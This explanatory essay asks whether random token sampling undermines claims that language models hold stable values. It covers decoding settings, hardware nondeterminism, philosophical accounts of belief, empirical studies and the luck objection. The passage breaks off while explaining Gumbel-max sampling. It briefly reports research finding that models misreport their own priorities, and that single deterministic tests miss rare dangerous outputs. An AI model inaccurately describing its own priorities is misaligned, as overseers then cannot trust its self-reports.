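# Does random sampling undermine the claim that a language model has stable values?

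## How sampling makes a model's answers vary

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every word that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce answers that disagree.

This variation complicates descriptions of models as honest, cautious or kind, because the developers, journalists and researchers who use these words usually mean traits that last from one conversation to the next. Suppose someone asks a model 100 times whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, using the same words in a fresh conversation each time. Eighty answers advise telling the friend and twenty advise withholding the truth. Only the random draws differ between runs. One observer will see a firm tendency towards honesty with some noise. Another will see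 a weighted coin, and will point out that if 10,000 people ask the question, about 2,000 will be advised to withhold the truth. It helps to know what produces the 80/20 split when choosing between these interpretations, because the split depends partly on the model and partly on settings that an engineer can quickly change.

### From scores to a drawn token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. A logit can be any number, negative ones included, and a higher logit means a likelier token. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

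p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Sampling is this repeated drawing of tokens, and a sample is one complete answer.

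Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, which widens the gaps between them, while a temperature of 2 halves every logit and narrows the gaps.

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
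|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding. Temperature changes how often the lower-ranked tokens are chosen, but not the ranking itself. Because dividing by zero is undefined, software treats temperature 0 as an instruction to choose the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

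In the case of the unwelcome truth, suppose for simplicity that the answer depends on one token, and that at temperature 1 "tell" has probability 0.8 and "withhold" 0.2. The odds of "tell" are then 4 to 1, and a temperature of T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At temperature 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, so the model answers "tell" about 94% of the time. At temperature 2 they are 2 to 1, and it answers "tell" about 67% of the time. At temperature 0 it always answers "tell". The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same at all four temperatures.

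Most operators also use a cut-off. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens from most to least likely, adds up their probabilities until the total reaches p, and discards the remaining tokens. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens in the table reach 0.91, so the third is discarded and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2, the first two reach only about 0.81, so the third stays in. A cut-off can remove a minority answer altogether. With top-p at 0.75, "tell" reaches the cut-off by itself at 0.8, so "withhold" never appears, however many times a tester asks the question.

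Temperature, top-p and top-k are decoding settings, the rules for turning probabilities into text. The 100 answers estimate the response distribution, which is the probability of each possible answer to a prompt from a model with given decoding settings. An 80 to 20 split describes the model and its settings together, so a report of the split is incomplete without the settings.

The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks patternless but follows entirely from a starting number, the seed. In slides on text watermarking, Raschka (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The software always picks "overcast" with seed 42 and "grey" with seed 99. Someone who controls the seed can therefore replay a choice exactly, which bears on whether the choice was a matter of luck. On Raschka's reading of Anthropic's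 materials, watermarking derives the seed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. This tilts the choice among the likely candidates in a pattern that someone with the key can later look for. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list a text watermark on several models, including Claude Opus 4.7. The draw behind a commercial chatbot's word may therefore follow from a key and the words before it, so a tester should not assume that repeated samples are as independent as coin tosses.

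### What still varies at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so on an ideal computer it would give the same answer every time. On real computers it often does not, because of arithmetic and hardware. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this leftover variation from the variation due to sampling, which is a design choice that an operator can switch off.

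Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) equals 0.6. Running a language model takes a vast number of such sums, and graphics processors split each one into parts and combine the parts in an order that can vary. A provider's server also processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software splits the sums, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a user's logits. Joshi and colleagues credit Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with identifying this batching effect as a main reason why commercial models look erratic to users even at temperature 0.

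The last digits seldom matter, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny numerical shift can reverse their order, so that greedy decoding picks the other word and the rest of the answer may change. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, add that deep networks can themselves magnify small numerical differences. They also treat this irrepeatability as a step towards lifelike autonomy, but rounding errors don't support that conclusion. Engineers can remove much of the variation by forcing every sum into a fixed order, though this makes the model somewhat slower.

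In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) propose expressing the variation that remains at temperature 0 as a temperature. If a system set to 0 varies as much as a noise-free system would at 0.05, its equivalent temperature is 0.05 in that environment. An environment is a particular mix of hardware, batch size and load. Background temperature is the average equivalent temperature over environments: T_bg = E[Tₙ(I)], where Tₙ(I) is the equivalent temperature in environment I.

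Messina and Scotta had no ideal system to compare with, so they used small models on stable local installations as stand-ins. They asked SmolLM3-3B 200 questions, 32 times each at every temperature on a grid from 0 to 1, and recorded the largest share of word-for-word identical answers to each question. They then asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano the same questions 100 times each at temperature 0 and found the temperature at which SmolLM3-3B's pattern of shares was closest, which was 0.05. With a second stand-in, Llama-3.2-3B, the closest match was at 0.10, and they report the average, 0.075. In a shorter run of 30 questions, they estimated 0.065 for gemini-2.0-flash, 0.015 for grok-3-mini and 0 for claude-sonnet-4, which gave identical answers every time.

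These figures are rough. The estimate for gpt-4.1-nano doubles with a different stand-in, which also shows that a given temperature does not mean the same thing on two different models. All the answers were 32 tokens or shorter, which left little room for texts to drift apart, and all four models are now old. The order of magnitude is still useful. If numerical noise really acts like a temperature of 0.075, the formula above gives its effect on a one-token answer. Odds of 4 to 1 become roughly a hundred million to 1, so such noise could never make an 80–20 model waver visibly at temperature 0. A model at 51 to 49, however, would still give the less likely answer about 37 times in 100. Numerical noise can therefore decide a near-tie, but it cannot produce the split in the case of the unwelcome truth, which comes from deliberate sampling.

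### Three meanings of "consistent"

Two engineers who disagree about whether a model is consistent may both be right, because "consistent" can refer to at least three goals. Joshi and colleagues define them, from strictest to loosest, as bitwise determinism, distributional reproducibility and semantic stability.

Bitwise determinism means that the same prompt yields the same characters on every run, whatever else the server is doing. Programmers want this when debugging, and so do some auditors. Distributional reproducibility means that the response distribution stays the same, though individual answers may differ. If the model in the unwelcome-truth example gives 80 "tell" answers this week, 78 next week and 83 on different hardware, it easily meets this standard, because chance alone would produce differences of that size. Semantic stability means that the meaning or outcome stays the same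 even if the wording varies.

A model can meet one of these goals and fail another. If it writes 100 differently worded letters that all recommend telling the friend, the meaning is stable even though the text is not identical. The 80–20 model fails on meaning, since "tell" and "withhold" are opposite pieces of advice, but its distribution may be completely stable. At temperature 0, on hardware that gives repeatable results, the same model with the same weights meets all three goals for this prompt. A claim about what a model values presumably has little to do with identical text, as nobody calls a person fickle for phrasing the same advice in two ways. It is much harder to say whether such a claim requires stable meaning or only a stable distribution, and most of the dispute over sampling and values depends on the answer.

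### Why temperature 0 does not reveal the "real" answer

When an answer is a single token, setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) shows which option is most probable, which is enough for someone who only needs to know the top option. This partly supports the view that sampling is just noise obscuring the model's real answer.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) shows which answer a model ranks first, but not by how much. A model that gives "tell" a probability of 0.51 and a model that gives it 0.99 both answer "tell" 100 times out of 100 at temperature 0, numerical noise aside. At temperature 1, the first answers "tell" about half the time and the second about 99 times in 100. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate small differences. Two models that give "tell" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 are nearly the same, but at temperature 0 one always recommends telling and the other always recommends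 withholding. A tester who saw only those outputs would conclude that the models hold contrary values.

With longer answers, greedy decoding (temperature 0) can reach a conclusion that isn't the model's most likely one, because it picks the most likely token at each step without considering where that token leads. Suppose a model opens its answer with "Honestly" 40% of the time, "Friendship" 35% and "Sometimes" 25%, and that answers with the first opening always end in "tell" while the others always end in "withhold". At temperature 0 the verdict is always "tell", but at temperature 1 it is "withhold" 60% of the time. It would be odd to call "tell" the model's real verdict just because it follows the most likely opening word.

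Joshi and colleagues go much further, arguing that deterministic inference "kills" a model's capacity to express uncertainty, among other things. In their experiments, tests that used one deterministic answer per prompt understated the risk of dangerous outputs, some of which appeared only when the researchers drew many samples and varied the prompts. This matters for claims about values because one greedy answer would miss a rare departure from honesty. The researchers' disagreement with Thinking Machines Lab, which treats the numerical variation as a bug to fix, seems smaller than their title suggests. An engineer can fix the order of every sum and still sample, recording a seed for each run. Seeds 1 to 100 would then yield 100 varied answers, each exactly repeatable, and testers could still see the response distribution. They lose that information when they look at only one answer, which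 exact arithmetic does not require.

### Which models still let users set the temperature

Users of many of the strongest commercial models can no longer choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, instructs users to remove temperature and top-p from any request unless its reasoning effort (how much working the model produces before it answers) is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so their users cannot set a temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. The same instruction applies to the option that returns token probabilities, which would otherwise have let a tester read some of the margins directly.

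Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and the company's Opus models have rejected any non-default value since Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic adds that using temperature 0 to get repeatable answers "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the settings. The Chinese company Moonshot AI fixes both temperature and top-p on Kimi K2.6, with top-p set to 0.95.

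Older models let users set the temperature more freely, but their defaults differ. AWS's *Request and Response* page for Claude models gives a range of 0 to 1 with a default of 1, and sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0. Moonshot's earlier models default to 0, 0.6 or 1 depending on the series, so two testers who both report "default settings" may have used quite different temperatures.

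People who run a model on their own machines can choose any temperature, as Messina and Scotta did with their stand-ins. With GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, a tester who wants to know how firmly the model favours "tell" has to ask the question many times and count the answers, and the count applies to the model at the setting the provider chose.

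## What it means to say that a model holds a value

The claim that a model is honest can be modest or very strong. An 80–20 split in its sampled answers is compatible with the modest versions but contradicts some of the strong ones, so anyone testing the claim should first state it in full. At a minimum, a value is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others across many situations. Philosophers disagree about whether a value requires anything more, and about whether it would belong to the trained weights, the product built on them, the character the product presents, or a single conversation.

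### Four kinds of claim

In its weakest sense, the claim that a model values candour means that the model usually favours telling people unwelcome truths. This allows for exceptions, so 80 "tell" answers out of 100 are consistent with it. But all 100 answers come from one question. The same model might recommend silence about a bad haircut and candour about a cheating partner, and repeating the original question would not reveal this. The range of questions therefore matters more for this kind of claim than the variation between runs.

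The claim that a model ranks one value above another is more demanding. Read strictly, "the model puts candour above comfort" implies that candour wins whenever the two conflict and nothing else is at stake, so each of the 20 "withhold" answers needs explaining. The model may have a fixed ranking that it sometimes fails to follow, its ranking may differ from run to run, or it may have no ranking. Random utility models make the first explanation precise by adding random noise to fixed preferences at each choice, but the 80–20 count alone is consistent with all three.

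A limit such as "the model never deceives" allows no exceptions, so one clear case refutes it. The 20 "withhold" answers refute a different limit, "the model never advises withholding an unwelcome truth", because a model that advises a user to keep quiet has not deceived the user. To test the limit on deception, a tester needs prompts that give the model itself something to lie about. Even then, a model that breaks a limit once in 100 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a breach, so a clean record of that length doesn't show that it never does.

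A model is committed to candour if it endorses candour as its own value and treats its departures from it as failures. People who are committed to candour also lapse sometimes, but they try to put it right. A model that answers "tell" in 80 of 100 conversations and "withhold" in 20 could therefore still be committed to candour, and answering "tell" in all 100 would not establish that it was. A tester could continue all 100 conversations and ask in each whether the advice was right. If the model often retracts "withhold" and seldom retracts "tell", that supports the claim of commitment. If it defends both answers equally well, the claim fails, even though the model has just as strong a tendency to answer "tell". The tester needs to ask in all 100 conversations because a model that backs down whenever it is questioned would look principled if it were asked only about its "withhold" answers.

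### Values as patterns of behaviour

Whether random sampling counts against the claim that a model holds a value also depends on what an attitude is. Philosophers use "attitude" for beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states. Philosophers have written more about whether models have beliefs than about whether models have values, but most of the arguments apply to both.

On a dispositional account, having an attitude is being disposed to act and react in certain ways. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, calls such views superficialism because they count only facts near the surface, namely what someone would do, think and consciously feel, regardless of the underlying mechanism. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous refuses to wear them, recoils at the sight of them and thinks less of a friend's taste if the friend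 buys a pair. Schwitzgebel likens beliefs to personality traits, and the comparison suits values even better. The best argument for the account is practical. People want to know what a friend thinks of dungarees because they want to know what she would do and feel, and the underlying mechanism matters only so far as it supports those dispositions.

Critics object that a scientific account should describe the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Schwitzgebel answers that psychologists can study extraversion without first finding it in the brain. Consciousness is a harder problem when applying the account to AI, because Schwitzgebel's "surface" includes conscious experience and nobody knows whether models have any. He therefore defines "belief*", which leaves out conscious experience. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly describes models as quasi-agents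 with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

The more a model's answers vary by chance, the weaker the case for saying it has a belief*. A model has the belief* that P if, among other things, it consistently affirms P when asked, rarely denies it, draws the obvious inferences and keeps to it until new evidence arrives. Schwitzgebel found that ChatGPT 4.5, now an old model, sometimes ranked waffles above eggs, sometimes did the reverse and sometimes declined to choose. He concluded that it probably had no belief* on the matter. By that standard, the 80–20 model does not believe* that the user should tell the friend, since one denial in five is not rare. It could still have candour as a trait, just as an extravert can stay at home one evening in five. Schwitzgebel sets no exact threshold and recommends attributing a belief* when doing so is good enough for the purpose. Four candid answers in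 five might be enough for a journalist describing a chatbot's manner, but not for a clinic that wants every patient to hear the truth.

Interpretationists also look to behaviour, but their test is how well an attitude explains it. On this view, as Lederman and Mahowald describe it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is accurate, covers many situations that someone could specify in advance, and makes predictions easy to derive. An apple's "desire" to fall doesn't meet this standard, because nobody can say when the apple wants to fall independently of whether it falls. A friend's desire for coffee does explain their behaviour well, and predicting that behaviour from atomic physics would be impractical. Much of interpretationism's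 appeal is that it explains how ancient people could be right about one another's beliefs while being wrong about biology. The view extends easily to models. If a user mentions that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may add that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. It is far easier to predict this by supposing that the model believes what it was told than by calculating from its weights.

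On this account, chance makes predictions less accurate but does not rule out an attitude. Even a forecaster who knew the whole response distribution could predict a single answer from the 80–20 model only 80% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald accept local inconsistency in models, as they accept speech errors in people, and would deny that a model has any beliefs only if it were radically inconsistent about everything. "The model favours candour" fits the 100 answers no better than "this prompt yields 'tell' with probability 0.8". Attributing that value to the model is useful only if it also predicts answers to other questions, which is a harder test than allowing for chance.

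The main objection is that small changes of wording can produce very different behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible replies. Each session may be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the shifting answers may all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. A goal of pleasing the user does little to explain sampled variation, since it gives the model no reason to tell 80 users one thing and 20 the opposite when all 100 send identical words. Treating each session as a separate agent fits this variation better, but then the value belongs to the conversation rather than the model.

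Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) also point out, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, that an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its actions if its desires are known, or its desires if its beliefs are known. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, but a model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. A "withhold" answer might reflect a low regard for candour or an assumption that the friend already knows.

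### Values as states inside the model

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that an attitude requires more than the right behaviour. It also requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role in what the system does. The best argument for this is that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is only a giant table of stored replies. The table could give the same answers as a candid model, but most people would hesitate to say that it values anything.

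Researchers can examine a language model's internal activity directly. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment on a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The experimenters trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, although nobody had shown the model a board or told it the rules.

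On a representational account, the random draw matters little. In the unwelcome truth example, the same weights process the same prompt 100 times, so the internal state just before the first draw is the same in every run, apart from rounding errors. If a state representing candour raises the probability of "tell" to 0.8, that state is also present in the 20 runs that end in "withhold".

The usual objection to representationalism is that a model can represent something without wanting it, as when it represents candour while writing dialogue for a liar. To count as a value, the representation would also have to steer what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a representation can even count as a belief if it fails to guide behaviour stably across prompts. Representationalists therefore have more reason to worry about a model whose advice changes with the wording of the prompt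 than about one whose advice varies at random on a fixed prompt.

### The case that outputs express no attitudes

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all such attributions. They argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. If they are right, a model that outputs "Tell your friend" expresses no view about whether to tell the friend.

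Part of Hattangadi and Schoubye's argument relies on sampling. They imagine asking a New Yorker named Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU. She can phrase her answer in many ways, but every phrasing gives the same directions. A model's candidate tokens have no such shared meaning, and at any temperature above zero the model may contradict itself on the same question with nothing in the context to explain the difference. This account treats chance as stronger evidence against an attitude than any of the other accounts do, and the 80–20 model is the kind of system it has in view.

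The argument depends less on sampling than it first appears to, though. A model that recommends telling the friend 9,999 times in 10,000 also draws its tokens at random, yet nearly all its answers have the same content, as Sita's do. At temperature 0, on hardware that gives repeatable results, a fixed prompt no longer produces contradictory answers, but Hattangadi and Schoubye would still deny that the model intends anything. Their case must therefore depend on their other arguments, about how models encode text and what training rewards.

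Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a model encodes "bat" identically for the animal and the sports equipment. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the model does start from the same vector (list of numbers) for both, but its attention layers then update each word's vector using the words before it, so the two uses can end up with different vectors. Hattangadi and Schoubye also argue that training only teaches a model to predict tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it. This reply addresses the doubt about representation better than the doubt about intention.

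*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that people's existing practice of describing models as knowing, believing and wanting things gives us a reason to accept those descriptions, though further evidence could overturn it. The argument applies to mental states that require few metaphysical assumptions, and the paper calls for more caution about consciousness. Claims about a model's tendencies and orderings fit this position, but the claim that a model stands by a value as its own may not, depending on how much "its own" implies.

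### Whether attributed attitudes predict new answers

Both behavioural accounts need evidence that attributing attitudes helps to predict what a model will do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many prompts. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They gave nine models 16 prompts per case, all at temperature 1. Three prompts asked how likely something was, such as that a given player was the werewolf. The other 13 asked for a decision, most with a stated threshold, betting odds or costs of error.

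For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed this relationship:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

Here z is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). α sets how much belief it takes to switch the answer, and β sets how sharply the answer changes around that point. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the likelihood answers to predict the decisions, and inferred z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers.

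The concordance index measures how well predictions rank the cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the most capable models, it was between 0.8 and 0.95. The inferred belief accounted for 60–90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models did much worse. Asking the best models once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

These answers were all sampled, so attributed beliefs can evidently be useful despite random sampling. The formula also allows two readings of an 80–20 split. With α at 0 and β at 1, a belief of 0.8 produces "yes" 80% of the time. With β at 5, a belief of only 0.57 produces the same split, while a belief of 0.8 produces "yes" 99.9% of the time. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models switch answers more sharply as belief changes, so when a strong model's answers vary, a belief near the switching point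 is the likelier explanation. However, the study concerns beliefs, and many of its prompts specified a goal, so it is much weaker evidence of what a model favours when nobody sets one.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, June 2026) came closer to studying values by asking models to make trade-offs. In one theme, the model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each drug was better than the other on at least one attribute, so the choice reflected a priority. Two other themes dealt with public policy and software. Freedman and Toni used 400 problems per theme to estimate how heavily a model weighted each attribute and another 100 to test the estimates. They presented each problem in four versions, varying the order of the attributes and swapping the option labels, and sampled each version three times.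 They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, clearly better than a rule that counts all attributes equally. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it as decisive in at most 0.3% of answers. These results suggest that the models have real priorities. The models were much worse at identifying those priorities. The attribute a model named as most important matched the one with the most estimated influence only 61.0% of the time. In follow-up tests on 314 cases where the two differed, removing the attribute with the most estimated influence changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. Asking a model what it values is therefore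 an unreliable way to establish that it holds a commitment.

On average, two answers to the same problem agreed 73.3% of the time across all versions and repeats. An 84–16 split would produce about the same agreement, so these models' answers varied roughly as much as those of the model in the unwelcome-truth case, though part of the variation came from the changes in presentation. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have only a "weak, decision-local" form of belief, meaning probabilistic priorities within one narrow kind of task. All four models are small by current standards, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that larger ones might be more coherent.

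### Choosing what holds the value

A claim that a model holds a value also needs to specify what "the model" means. It may mean the weights alone, or the weights together with their decoding settings and system prompt (an operator's standing instructions), which is what people use in a product. It may also mean a persona, a character the model presents and a prompt can change, or a particular conversation so far.

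A value can be stable for one of these and not for another. Suppose two companies build on the same weights. One runs a bereavement service and instructs the model to be gentle, and the model answers "tell" 35 times in 100. The other runs a feedback service and asks for bluntness, and the model answers "tell" 97 times in 100. If both rates hold steady from week to week, each product has a stable leaning, but the weights have no single leaning that covers both. Sampling settings can also make a difference. If a top-p cut-off removes "withhold", then "never advises withholding" is true of the weights with that setting but false of the same weights without it.

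Consistency within a conversation can also differ from consistency across a product. A model usually builds on what it has already written, so a conversation that opens with "withhold" may continue with that advice for a dozen turns. Every conversation could then be consistent while the product as a whole remains split 80–20. The reverse can also happen, if a model answers "tell" in 99 of 100 fresh conversations but changes its answer in most of them once the user objects.

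Smolin and Wilder measured something similar in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They sampled five passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which passage came before. A few random draws early in a conversation can therefore shift the belief expressed later in it. Answers given after one passage still helped predict answers given after another, though usually less well, so the weights do contribute something that stays the same across conversations.

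Philosophers disagree about which entity would hold the value. Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity, if any, is a mind, and find three candidates strongest: the virtual instance, the persona within an instance, and the persona at the level of the model. The virtual instance has some psychological continuity because the model's attention mechanism links each new token to earlier ones. Their case for personas draws on research into persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Personas are hard to test because, as Smith and colleagues describe, models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to role-play. A prompt meant to test a persona's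 honesty may therefore replace that persona with another.

For most practical decisions, it makes sense to attribute a value to the weights together with their settings and system prompt, because operators deploy and testers sample that combination. A claim about the weights alone is stronger and needs evidence from many prompts and settings. A claim about one conversation is useful to someone who is halfway through a long task and wants to know whether to rely on the model for the rest of it. In the running example, the 80–20 result supports the claim, "With the provider's settings and no system prompt, this model usually recommends telling a friend an unwelcome truth when a user asks in these words." Removing any of those qualifications would require more evidence.

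### What Anthropic says about Claude's values

Developers' own statements often combine several kinds of claim. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character that the company hopes to give its models. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to the people it talks to or actively deceive them. Anthropic does not make honesty an absolute prohibition, but calls it close to one. The rule covers white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. It applies to Claude's own sincere assertions, so Claude could advise a user to keep quiet without breaking it.

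Anthropic also hopes that Claude will examine these values and endorse them as its own, which would be a commitment. The company concedes that training on the document shapes any such endorsement, so it does not treat the endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. The models that Freedman and Toni tested often misreported their own priorities, which is a separate reason for caution.

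Anthropic attributes values to something broader than a single product. The constitution compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same from role to role, which implies honesty across personas and system prompts. Anthropic presents this as an aim and acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect. To test whether Anthropic has succeeded, a researcher would have to sample Claude in many roles, under many operators' instructions, and decide beforehand how many lies in 10,000 answers are compatible with "basically never" lying.

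## Whether the luck objection applies to sampled answers

Counting the lies in 10,000 answers shows how often a model lies, but not whether its honest answers came from a value or from lucky draws. Philosophers have a similar worry about people. If someone could have chosen differently with everything before the choice unchanged, the choice seems to be a matter of luck, and therefore poor evidence of what they care about.

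Critics usually aim this argument, the luck objection, at libertarians about free will, who hold that people sometimes act freely and could not do so if earlier events determined all their choices. Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, follows the philosopher Christopher Franklin in reducing it to two premises:

1. If an action is undetermined, it is a matter of luck.
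2. If an action is a matter of luck, it is not free.

Together they imply that no undetermined action is free, which contradicts libertarianism. "Free" here means under the person's control to the degree that moral responsibility requires.

A critic needs two further premises to use the luck objection against the claim that a model values candour, because that claim isn't about freedom. The first is that an answer outside the model's control doesn't express any of the model's values. The second is that a model holds no value on a matter if none of its individual answers expresses one.

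Whether sampled answers are lucky depends on the definition of luck. Cogley considers calling an outcome lucky when something other than the agent helps to determine it, as when a gust of wind carries a golfer's ball into the hole. A human choice can be undetermined without being lucky in this sense, if only the person's own beliefs, desires and resolutions influence it. But the random number that selects each token in a sampled answer comes from outside the weights, like the wind in the golf example. If the weights are supposed to hold the value, then all 100 answers about the unwelcome truth are lucky, both the 80 that advise telling it and the 20 that advise withholding it. If the sampling software is also counted as part of what holds the value, the number generator is no longer external, but a seed taken from the computer's clock still is.

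### Alice and the thousand replays

Peter van Inwagen's rollback argument illustrates the objection. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing before her choice determines it. God returns the universe to its exact state just before she chose, lets events unfold again, and repeats this a thousand times. After 726 replays, Alice has lied in about half and told the truth in the rest. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching would conclude that the outcome of the next replay is a matter of chance. Alice made her original choice in the same conditions, so that was also a matter of chance, and it is hard to see how she could have controlled it.

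Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* breaks the argument into three premises. The first is that the proportion of lies converges on a definite number as the number of replays increases. The second is that, if it does, each choice, including the original one, had a definite probability of being a lie. The third is that an act with a definite probability beforehand cannot be free. Buchak illustrates the convergence with 35 lies in 100 replays, 326 in 1,000 and 3,076 in 10,000, which would suggest a probability of about 30%.

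Most of van Inwagen's critics deny that a definite probability rules out freedom. Buchak instead argues that we have no reason to expect the proportion of lies to converge. The law of large numbers guarantees convergence only for events that already have a fixed probability, so van Inwagen cannot use it to show that Alice's choice has one. She might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11.

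This defense does not work for a language model, because the probability that Buchak says Alice may lack is an explicit number in the computer's memory. If "tell" has probability 0.8 and the draws are independent, 10,000 runs will give about 8,000 "tell" answers, and the count will fall outside the range from 7,880 to 8,120 in only about 3 of every 1,000 such sets of runs. The rollback also does not require God, since a tester who asks the same question in 100 fresh conversations is already doing something close to it.

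### What counts as replaying a model

A rollback restores everything to its state before the choice. For a model, the result depends on whether the rollback also restores the random number generator. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers distinguishes a literal reading of what a model is from an idealised one.

On the literal reading, a model runs on a deterministic machine. A random number generator produces a number between 0 and 1. The software goes through the tokens in a fixed order, adding up their probabilities, and picks the token that takes the total past that number. If "tell" comes first with probability 0.8, any number below 0.8 produces "tell" and any other number produces "withhold". The same seed produces the same number, so if a "withhold" run is replayed a thousand times with its seed restored, every replay gives "withhold".

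The luck objection, as stated for undetermined actions, does not apply to a system whose sampling is determined by a seed, but a similar problem remains. Buchak points out that if a coin flip determines what someone does, the act is no more up to that person than if earlier events had fixed it. If the seed comes from the clock, the answer still depends on luck, because a user who pressed Enter a moment later might have received the opposite advice.

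On the idealised reading, the token is truly random, with the probabilities the model computed, and each replay samples it again. Beckers argues that people intend models to be understood this way, because the literal reading makes too much depend on irrelevant details. If the seed is taken from the time of execution, for example, the most likely answer to a different prompt could change from Tuesday to Wednesday.

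Beckers mainly asks what a model might have answered if the prompt had been different. On the idealised reading, the answer to the old prompt carries no information about the answer to the new one, so finding out requires running the new prompt. But when the prompt stays the same, Beckers holds the actual outcome fixed, so the answer the model gave keeps a probability of 1. A rollback concerns the chances just before the draw, which fresh runs estimate, so it is not a counterfactual in Beckers's sense.

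A third approach, the Gumbel method, saves the random noise from a run and reuses it with a new prompt. For each token i, the software draws a number uᵢ evenly between 0 and 1 and turns it into Gumbel noise:

gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

The Gumbel-max method draws independent standard Gumbel noise gᵢ for each token, adds it to the token's logit divided by the temperature, zᵢ / T + gᵢ, and chooses the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling.

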